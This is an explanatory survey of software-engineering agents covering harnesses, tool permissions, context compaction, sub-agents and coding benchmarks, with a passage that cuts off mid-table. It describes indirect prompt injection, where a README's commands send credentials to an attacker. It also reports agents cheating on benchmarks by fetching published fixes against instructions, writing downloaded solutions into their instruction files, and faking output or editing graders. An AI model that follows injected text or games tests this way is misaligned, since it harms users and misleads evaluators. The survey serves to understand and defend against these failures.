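# Software-engineering agents that use tools, run for many turns and work in groups, and the security risks this creates

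## What a software-engineering agent is and how it works

A software-engineering agent, or coding agent, is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result. Developers use them to fix bugs, add features and review other people's changes. The best-known products are recent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) includes release histories from a public package registry, where Anthropic's Claude Code first appears in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June.

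Before software-engineering agents, there were code completion tools, which take the text around the cursor and propose the next line or function. The programmer accepts, changes or ignores the proposal, and nothing runs until the programmer runs it. With an agent, a program runs the commands and saves the edits that the model outputs, then returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. A person may see only the beginning and end of this exchange.

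### The loop

In the notation of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, minus the index that numbers the agents, one round of the loop is

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, and $h_0$ contains only the task. The language model $\pi$ takes the history and outputs the next action $\alpha_t$, which is always a tool call (the name of a tool and values for its parameters). The environment $E$ (the files, the shell, the network) returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ appends the action and observation to the history. If the history exceeds the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model can take in, part of it must be removed.

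The equations leave out how the loop ends. In Codex, as the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains, it ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One round of acting and reading is a turn. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final answer, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.)

Suppose the developer of an online shop tells an agent in one sentence that the product page crashes for products with no reviews. In turn 1 the model calls the shell to search the code for the word "rating", and the observation is a list of three files. In turn 2 it opens one of them and finds a function, `average_rating`, that divides the sum of the ratings by their number, which is a division by zero when there are no reviews. In turn 3 it edits the function to return an empty value in that case.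 In turn 4 it runs the tests, and one fails because the page template tries to round the empty value. In turn 5 it opens the template, in turn 6 it edits the template to display "no reviews yet", and in turn 7 it reruns the tests, which all pass. In turn 8 the model writes a short description of the two edits, with no tool call, and the loop stops.

A completion tool could have produced the edit in turn 3, but the repair in turn 6 needed the test output from turn 4, which did not exist when the developer typed the request. The developer chose none of the seven actions, and the material that shaped each one came mostly from the repository.

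The model retains nothing between turns, so the harness sends the history again with every call. The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Bolin describes how Codex reduces the computation this requires by leaving the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, so that the provider can reuse the work already done on it.

### The parts around the model

The program around the model is the harness. It supplies the model's context, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses as they stood in July 2026, using a circulated snapshot for Claude Code, which is closed-source. They describe seven subsystems that every harness design has to address: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, permissions, the coordination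 of several agents, and extensions. The smallest harness, a research tool called mini-SWE-agent, needs about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, a shell. Claude Code provides 43 tools. According to the makers' own benchmark figures, mini-SWE-agent solves tasks at a similar rate to the larger harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the additional code in the larger ones mainly provides safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility.

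The model receives each tool as a definition consisting of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. A shell alone lets the model run nearly any command a developer can type, from running tests to downloading a package. File tools only read, search or edit files. Web tools search for pages and fetch them, which brings in text from outside the project. Agents can connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a separate program that makes a service, such as a database or an issue tracker, available to the model as additional tools.

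Three other parts of the agent consist of text. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is stored in the repository or the user's settings, and the harness loads it as guidance on, for example, how to run the tests or which style to follow. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, which change how the agent works, from MCP services, which add something the agent can call. Memory is a set of notes kept from one session to the next.

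Many people therefore have a hand in what the model reads.

| What the model reads | Who writes it |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt and built-in tool definitions | The maker of the harness |
| Definitions of MCP tools | The author of each server |
| Instruction files | The user, or anyone whose changes the project accepts |
| Skills | Whoever published the package |
| Memory | Often an agent, in an earlier session |
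| The task | The user, or whoever opened the issue that started the agent |
| Files, command output, web pages, tool results | Anyone able to put text there |

The user's prompt can be a tiny part of the model's first input. Paixão and colleagues installed 1,886 releases of five coding agents, gave each the same 21-character prompt and intercepted the first request to the model. In the latest releases, the prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. Tool definitions alone took up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters that Claude Code sent. A real task description would be longer, and the working directory was empty, so the request contained no repository text, but the harness maker still writes most of the model's first input. That text also changes between releases. One version of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which cut the request by almost three quarters,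 and the next version restored them a day later. Two experiments with the same model and prompt can therefore differ in most of their input if they use different releases of the agent.

Each message in a request carries a role, such as system, user or assistant, but the role doesn't always show who wrote the text. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, put some of their own text under the user's role and sometimes insert a short assistant reply that the model never generated.

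Memory also raises the question of who wrote the text an agent reads, because notes from one session can be used in later ones. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex runs a background process that extracts notes from past sessions and has a sub-agent consolidate them, while Gemini CLI puts the additions proposed by its extraction process in an inbox for the user to review. In Codex's design, a mistaken note can reach later sessions without anyone having read it.

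The model has no account of its own, so its commands run as the user or service that started the harness, with all of that account's access. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this ambient authority, meaning that tools inherit the credentials, network access and operating-system privileges of their surroundings, whether or not the task needs them. If the shop's developer had kept a cloud-storage key in the terminal's environment variables, the test run in turn 4 could have read it. An MCP tool instead acts with the credentials that someone configured for its server. In a company, those credentials may exceed the user's own rights. Goel describes an enterprise agent through which employees could obtain source code that they have no permission to open themselves.

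### When the history no longer fits

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and its reasoning tends to get worse well before the window is full. Long sessions therefore depend on compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with something shorter once it passes some threshold. For the versions it evaluated, the benchmark *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists thresholds of about 80% of a 200,000-token window for Claude Code and about 90% of a 272,000-token window for Codex. Some harnesses first drop or shrink old tool results, and most eventually ask a model to summarise the session.

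When an agent summarizes its history, it must choose what to keep before it knows what the next question will be. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how short the compacted history can be for a given set of possible questions and an acceptable error rate. The minimum length is exactly that of the shortest message in a known problem from communication theory, and better prompting cannot reduce it. In that problem, one party has the data, the other has the question, and only the first may send a message, once.

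They also tested a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items into its context, told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set, and then asked those questions. The answers were close to random guessing and far worse than those of a Bloom filter (a standard compact data structure for such questions) of the same size. A control experiment showed that the compaction caused the errors. An arbitrary list is about the hardest thing to summarise because, unlike a debugging session, it has no gist. In real use, compaction is more likely to lose details such as the exact error message, the reason for rejecting an earlier fix, or a restriction that the user mentioned an hour ago.

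The full transcript usually stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing an 800,000-token history from scratch into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for each query. Harnesses instead build each new summary on the previous one, so a detail lost in one compaction stays lost unless the agent looks it up again.

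### Sub-agents and the five arrangements

An agent can also save space in its context window by giving part of the task to another agent. An orchestrator divides the work, starts sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent usually has its own context. By March 2026, all five agents in the study by Paixão and colleagues could delegate work to sub-agents.

The orchestrator gives each sub-agent at least a description of its subtask. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, passes on no other part of the conversation. Codex can copy the whole history or only the last few turns, but it filters out the intermediate tool calls and the reasoning. The parent's permissions also limit what a sub-agent can do. Barbaste and colleagues report that a sub-agent in Codex inherits its parent's sandbox and command policy, and that in Hermes it can never have a tool that the parent lacks.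 OpenCode, another open-source harness, passes on the parent's prohibitions and its rules for directories outside the project. In Sema Code, sub-agents inherit the parent's permissions so that the user isn't prompted again, which means an approval given to one agent applies to several.

A sub-agent usually sends a single final message back to the orchestrator. Suppose the agent in the shop example had sent a sub-agent to find other code that uses `average_rating`. The sub-agent reads thirty files and reports two other uses, both of which handle an empty value. If one of them handles it by counting it as zero stars, which pushes every new product to the bottom of the listings, that detail stays in the sub-agent's history, which the orchestrator never sees. The orchestrator can also lose track of where a statement came from, because the sub-agent may reword a stranger's code comment and report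 it as its own finding. A group of agents has to condense into messages what a single agent would keep in one history, and Kim and colleagues call this general drawback a coordination tax.

They distinguish five arrangements by which agents can message which others. In the table, $n$ agents take up to $k$ turns each, and the last column gives the leading term of the number of model calls.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the results combine | Model calls |
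| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | Nobody: one agent, one history | Nothing to combine | $k$ |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator and sees no other agent's work | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | $nk$ |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | The orchestrator directs and checks the work over $r$ rounds | $rnk$ |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents seek consensus over $d$ rounds of debate | $dnk$ |
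| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some direct messages between sub-agents | The orchestrator combines the results after some exchange among peers | $rnk$, plus the peer rounds |

An agent that criticises and redoes its own draft still counts as a single agent, because the draft, criticism and revision are all in one history. The independent arrangement deliberately omits any comparison of answers, so any gain must come from working in parallel. Coding products mostly follow the centralised pattern, which Barbaste and colleagues found in all four harnesses from model companies and in most of the others. Claude Code's "agent teams" look closer to the hybrid pattern. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) defines them as a lead session coordinating peer sessions through a shared task list and mailboxes.

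### Where agents run

The most familiar kind of software-engineering agent is an assistant that runs on a developer's machine, in a terminal or code editor. It works under the developer's account, next to personal files and saved logins, and the developer is there to answer its questions.

A cloud agent works in a remote container. A user assigns it an issue (a bug report or feature request in the project's tracker). The agent then copies the repository, works unattended and delivers a branch or a pull request (a proposed change for others to review). OpenAI offers a cloud agent, Codex Cloud, and a local one, Codex CLI, on the same harness. The container keeps the agent off the developer's laptop but may still give it access to secrets. In one of Goel's scenarios, the container holds API keys and has a connection to internal services.

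Other agents start when an event occurs in the project. A triage agent labels or answers new issues, and a review agent comments on pull requests. A CI agent runs inside continuous integration, the automation that builds and tests a project's code, often with access tokens for the repository. Triage and review agents may run there too. On a public project, the event can come from a stranger, and the agent then starts with the stranger's text. Goel points out that an agent confined to its own container may be able to trigger a workflow that holds production credentials and the right to deploy, which effectively gives the agent the workflow's reach.

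Often nobody is present to approve actions during such a run. OpenCode handles this by refusing every action that would have needed approval. Gemini CLI has a mode, intended for CI and scripts, that approves every action.

### Injection and the usual safeguards

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an issue or a README, steer what it does. Goel gives the example of a README that recommends certain shell commands as part of analysing the code. The agent runs them, and they send credentials from its environment to the attacker. The attack works even when all the software functions correctly. In the notation above, the attacker writes part of an observation $o_t$, the observation joins the history, and the model picks its next action from that history. Roles are meant to give some text more weight than other text, but this weighting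 happens inside the model, and no separate program enforces it. The amount of harm depends on what the agent can access.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the harness carries it out. Users can typically approve once, approve always or refuse. OpenCode tries to limit "always" to a family of commands, so that choosing it for one `git commit` covers later commits but not other uses of git. Users who have to confirm every harmless status check soon approve without reading. Goel calls this approval fatigue.

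Auto mode addresses that problem by having a model review actions and letting those it judges safe run without asking the user, though the model can be wrong. In Claude Code, the reviewer is a classifier, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Codex similarly uses a separate model session, which checks the planned command against a written policy and refuses it if the check times out or returns a malformed answer.

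A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a running program can reach, whatever the model requests. On Linux, Codex can block network access and make the file system read-only except for chosen folders. Not every harness has a sandbox. Hermes relies on whatever isolation the user's chosen environment provides, and the developers of Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, argue in its documentation that users would mistake a partial sandbox for real protection. Even a harness with a sandbox can leave some tools uncovered. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool but not to tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

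## What coding benchmarks show about longer, tool-using work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of grading the results. The usual benchmark for models that write code used to be HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021. Each of its 164 problems consists of the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the body in one response, and a handful of small tests check it. The model doesn't search a repository, call tools or respond to error messages.

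SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in October 2023, draws its tasks from real repairs in 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair. Two sets of hidden tests then run on the agent's result. As OpenAI explains, the first set fails on the old code and passes after a correct repair, while the second passes both before and after, which catches changes that break something unrelated. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

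Suppose the shop's crash on products with no reviews were such a task, and the agent fixed it by displaying "no reviews yet". If the maintainers had written "not yet rated" and a hidden test searched the page for those words, the agent would fail, even though the page no longer crashes and the issue never specified any wording.

### SWE-bench from 2% to saturation

The best score in the original paper was 1.96%, for Anthropic's Claude 2. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single response without running anything, so this wasn't yet an agent in the present sense.

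In 2024 OpenAI had three experienced engineers independently read each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to weed out the bad ones. It kept 500, which became SWE-benchVerified. Current models solve nearly all of it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026), researchers outside Anthropic, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the 492 tasks that work without a network connection. It solved 422 of the 447 easier tasks and 36 of the 45 that annotators had expected to take a person more than an hour, or 93% overall.

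By then OpenAI had abandoned the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the full set of 500. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362.

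Those 82 flawed problems make the 93% score harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 left only 42 of the 500 problems unsolved or untried, so it must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. A flawed test still accepts a patch that makes the same arbitrary choices as the maintainers. A model gets the same score whether it arrives at those choices by following common conventions or by remembering the published fix.

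OpenAI's February post recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, as the replacement. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% has passed at least a third of the broken tasks. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, audits the full set and gives a lower figure of 15–24% unsolvable tasks, some because the tests require the exact class names the maintainers used. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

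The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's own SWE-bench Pro results for GPT-5.4. This supports the view that OpenAI calculated its results correctly, but the rerun doesn't protect against any of these problems because it used the same tasks.

### Terminal-Bench and other newer tests

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. In one task, the agent must fit two peaks in a spectrometer's measurements of graphene and write their parameters to a file. The agent is graded on the final state of the files and may use any program it can find or write.

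This benchmark had faults too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. After they repaired the defects in version 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

The same model can have several scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reports 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got about 81% using mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 88.8%, or 91.9% in a mode that adds sub-agents. The table in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77% in Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 leads that table with 87.64%, followed by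 GPT-6 Astra with 87.27%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers replaced its task set in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. Version 4.0 followed in August, with 66 tasks on which an agent may spend up to eight hours each. The maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. They removed two because every current model solved them in all five attempts, and another two because solutions had become public. Under Terminal-Bench's current numbering rules, a change in the first digit means that old runs no longer count and agents have to take the test again.

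These are some of the results as of 22 October 2026 from *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost of the full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
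| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 41.8% ± 3.2 | $2,700 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 19.1% ± 3.4 | $1,800 |

The margins reflect variation between runs, and those for the top two overlap. One task is worth 1.5 points. The table also mixes harnesses, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each run in their own developer's harness. Several developers, including these two, support the leaderboard experiments with grants.

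The top scores on three newer tests of long coding tasks are still below 50%. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first on all three, with 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench (work at the level of a senior engineer), 48.9% on LibraryDesignBench (designing code libraries that other agents can use) and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI (changes that span several files). In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build ten web applications from scratch, based on requirements documents. A grading program then tested each deployed site.

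### Measuring length in human time

Percentages on task sets that keep changing don't form a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures instead how long a task a model can handle, counting length as the time a skilled person needs. It gives a model tasks ranging from seconds to many hours of human work and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

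Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is measured in human time, not the agent's running time, which may be far shorter. Tasks of this length can't be handed over safely, since half of the attempts fail. The same curve gives a shorter horizon for an 80% success rate.

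METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The first two figures come from METR's January 2026 table, in which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours".

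METR considers estimates of the horizon $h$ above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating $h$ requires tasks both shorter and longer than $h$, including enough long tasks at which the model usually fails. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on its few failures or on the assumed shape of the curve, so horizons of 20 and 60 hours could fit the same results about equally well.

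### How much of a score belongs to the harness

GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by ten points, and the harness is an obvious possible cause. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested the effect of the harness by changing only the settings of a single harness. In the first configuration, the model always received its whole history, and the run stopped when the history no longer fitted in the context window. In the second, the harness shortened old tool results once the window was half full but kept the newest four whole. It also sent a reminder when the model got stuck, for example by repeating a command that had just failed, and guarded against a few predictable command errors.

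With a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6, and a window of 20,480 tokens, the first configuration solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the second solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, they solved 102 and 101. So the second configuration helped mainly by saving runs that would otherwise have run out of space, which didn't happen with the larger window. Three other small models also solved more tasks with the second configuration in the smaller window, one of them going from 22 to 53.

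Lewis concludes that a score reflects the model and harness together. The tight-window results support this, but the window was about a tenth of the 200,000 tokens that Claude Code has had. Lewis also ran each task only once per configuration. The second configuration used more than twice as many input tokens because its runs continued where the others stopped.

Liu and Han added the missing repeats by running seven models in three harnesses as shipped (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and rerunning many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model, which agrees with the makers' own figures that Barbaste and colleagues had compared.

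In one exception, OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B fell 8 to 9 points behind Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on the larger set of tasks. This is probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't. OpenCode lost 33 tasks after such cut-offs. In another exception, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With one model, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

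Together, the two studies suggest that a harness matters a great deal when the model is about to hit a limit, such as a full context window or a cut-off response, but that its effect is otherwise hard to distinguish from chance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) supports this for long AI research tasks, where three models ranked in the same order in every harness setting.

Many published comparisons are too small to be conclusive. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison using 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) cite Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another. Chance could explain a gap of that size, since ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points. But the lower-scoring harness also used 65 times as many input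 tokens, which chance can't explain.

### CWE-bench, a test of defensive work

Most security tests of agents measure attack, where success is easy to check because the exploit either works or doesn't. *CWE-bench*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), measures repair. They planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source repositories, covering 185 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. In each of 250 tasks, the agent receives the code and a description of the threats the system faces. It isn't told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places it affects, and it has an hour to find and fix everything.

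The reward is $R = S \cdot F$, where $S$ is 1 if the prepared exploits no longer work and $F$ is 1 if the software's normal functions still work. Deleting a file server's download feature would remove a vulnerability in that feature but score zero. Fixing two of three vulnerable handlers would also score zero if an exploit still works against the third.

Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 67.1% of single attempts and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each in a different harness, were within three percentage points of it on single attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6% and cost four cents an attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Memorized fixes probably don't explain these results, because the vulnerabilities are new and the graders reject the known upstream patch.

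A 67% pass rate is less reassuring to a defender than to someone fixing ordinary bugs. A third of the attempts left an exploit working, broke the software or ended in a refusal, and outside a benchmark there is no prepared exploit to show which of these happened. The test also covers only flaws in the code. Attack benchmarks measure whether someone could turn the agent itself against its user.

### What the agent may do during a test

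All of these scores required broad permissions. The agent runs shell commands, edits files and starts programs for up to eight hours without anyone approving its actions. Liu and Han's agents could connect only to the model and a local copy of software packages, and CWE-bench allows connections only to the model. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the internet open because its makers want to see agents use their full set of tools. They tell the agents not to search for solutions, and call this instruction "surprisingly effective".

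Models don't always follow instructions of that kind. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the scored trials, 96% passed when the model fetched the fix, compared with 71% when it never used the network. Liu and Han noticed the problem only when they searched the records of tool calls, and they threw out every result obtained with web access.

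Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a similar problem. The benchmark's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes an agent that downloaded solutions and wrote them into its own instruction file. The maintainers now require a full record of every passing trial and have another agent check it for shortcuts. Since version 3.0, grading has also run in a separate container that the agent cannot access. Snorkel AI has agents try to cheat on each task before approving it. It reports that they will read the test files, fake the output or edit the grading program.

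All these checks look for cheating on the task and would miss harm to the user, because the tests examine only the finished work. If the agent in the shop example had installed an unknown package while working, or copied the developer's cloud key into a log file, the tests would still pass. The test container also normally holds no key worth stealing, and nobody has planted hostile text in the issue.

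Caution can lower an agent's score. CWE-bench counts a refusal by the model's safety filter as a failed attempt. An agent that stopped to ask permission to install a package would get no answer, and the tests would run on its unfinished work.

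## Experiments comparing one agent with several

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about three points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the mode that adds sub-agents. The gain could come from dividing the work, or just from the extra computation that several agents use. To separate these causes, an experiment has to give one agent and a group the same tasks, model and tools, and measure how much computation each uses.

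### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two further benchmarks, both for coding, because Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 before those runs. This gave 260 configurations, all with the same prompts and tools. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score, so a fall from 50% to 45% would appear as −10%.

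| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
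| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis gained most from using several agents because its questions could be divided into parts that agents could start without each other's results. A single agent searched one source after another and covered too little. In a centralised group, separate agents read regulatory news, read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The groups assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up their budget on messages about the task.

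On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of group did slightly worse than one agent, but some of the differences are tiny. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With all eight models pooled, the hybrid groups solved about two fewer tasks than single agents in 160 attempts (51.1% against 52.2%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The independent groups solved about 12 fewer, and the centralised groups on Terminal-Bench about 11 fewer, and these differences are less likely to be due to chance. All the models date from 2025. Current models solve so many SWE-bench Verified tasks alone that a group has almost no room to improve on them.

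Kim and colleagues say they matched computation across arrangements, but their descriptions of the matching conflict. In one, every arrangement had the same maximum number of turns in total, so each member of a group had fewer. In another, all runs used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 on average. Yet a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid group took 44.3. Centralised groups and single agents had almost equal overall success rates (46.3% and 46.6%), but the groups solved less than a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens, which is only possible if they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups did worse on coding despite a larger budget, and part of their gain in finance may be due to that budget.

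The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications with the model Kimi K2 Turbo. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use rose with every agent added. Token use also doesn't measure whether the application works, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

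To predict when a group will help, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results. Its inputs were the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. For configurations left out of the fit, the regression explains 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A version with only capability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The regression is better at ranking arrangements, and correctly identifies the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations.

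Their main conclusion from the regression is that groups stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The term that represents this idea, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, is significant in the plain analysis but not after they account for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score on its own remains significant, but this only means that groups also do better on tasks that one agent finds easy. The table has exceptions to the 45% threshold in both directions. Decentralised groups gained on Workbench, where one agent already solved 62.9%, and no group gained much on Terminal-Bench, where one agent solved 34.4%.

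### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues define task-level error amplification as the group's error rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{group}}}{E_{\text{single}}}, \qquad E = 1 - \text{share of tasks solved}.$$

If one agent solves 60% of a set of tasks and a group solves 54%, the amplification is 0.46/0.40 = 1.15, so the group fails 15% more tasks. A value below 1 means the group fails fewer. The success rates above give an amplification of 1.16 for independent groups on SWE-bench Verified and 0.57 for centralised groups on financial analysis. Kim and colleagues give an approximate range of 1.1 to 1.3.

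Kim and colleagues also report much larger amplification figures of 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, derived from the tokens in the agents' transcripts. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53% of the time across the six benchmarks, so even a group that failed every task would have an amplification of only 1.9. Each arrangement has one such figure for all six benchmarks, and in the regression this figure has no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). Independent groups had the highest figure but did better than the other groups on Terminal-Bench.

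A breakdown by type of error gives more direct evidence that checking helps. Single agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Independent groups did so in 24.1% of cases, and centralised groups, where an orchestrator reviews the work, in 8.3%. Hybrid groups had their own problem, with misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases. No agent was trying to mislead the others in any of these cases.

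### Sub-agents that build a whole program

A bug fix usually changes a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide among agents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) therefore tested agents on building entire programs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program to rebuild (the reference program), which the agent can run on any input to compare results. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished code passes.

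The agents ran in Codex. In the multi-agent condition, one added sentence allowed the main agent to delegate to up to 20 sub-agents at a time and decide how to divide the work. The main agent typically started 7 to 10 sub-agents when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With sub-agents | Cost compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
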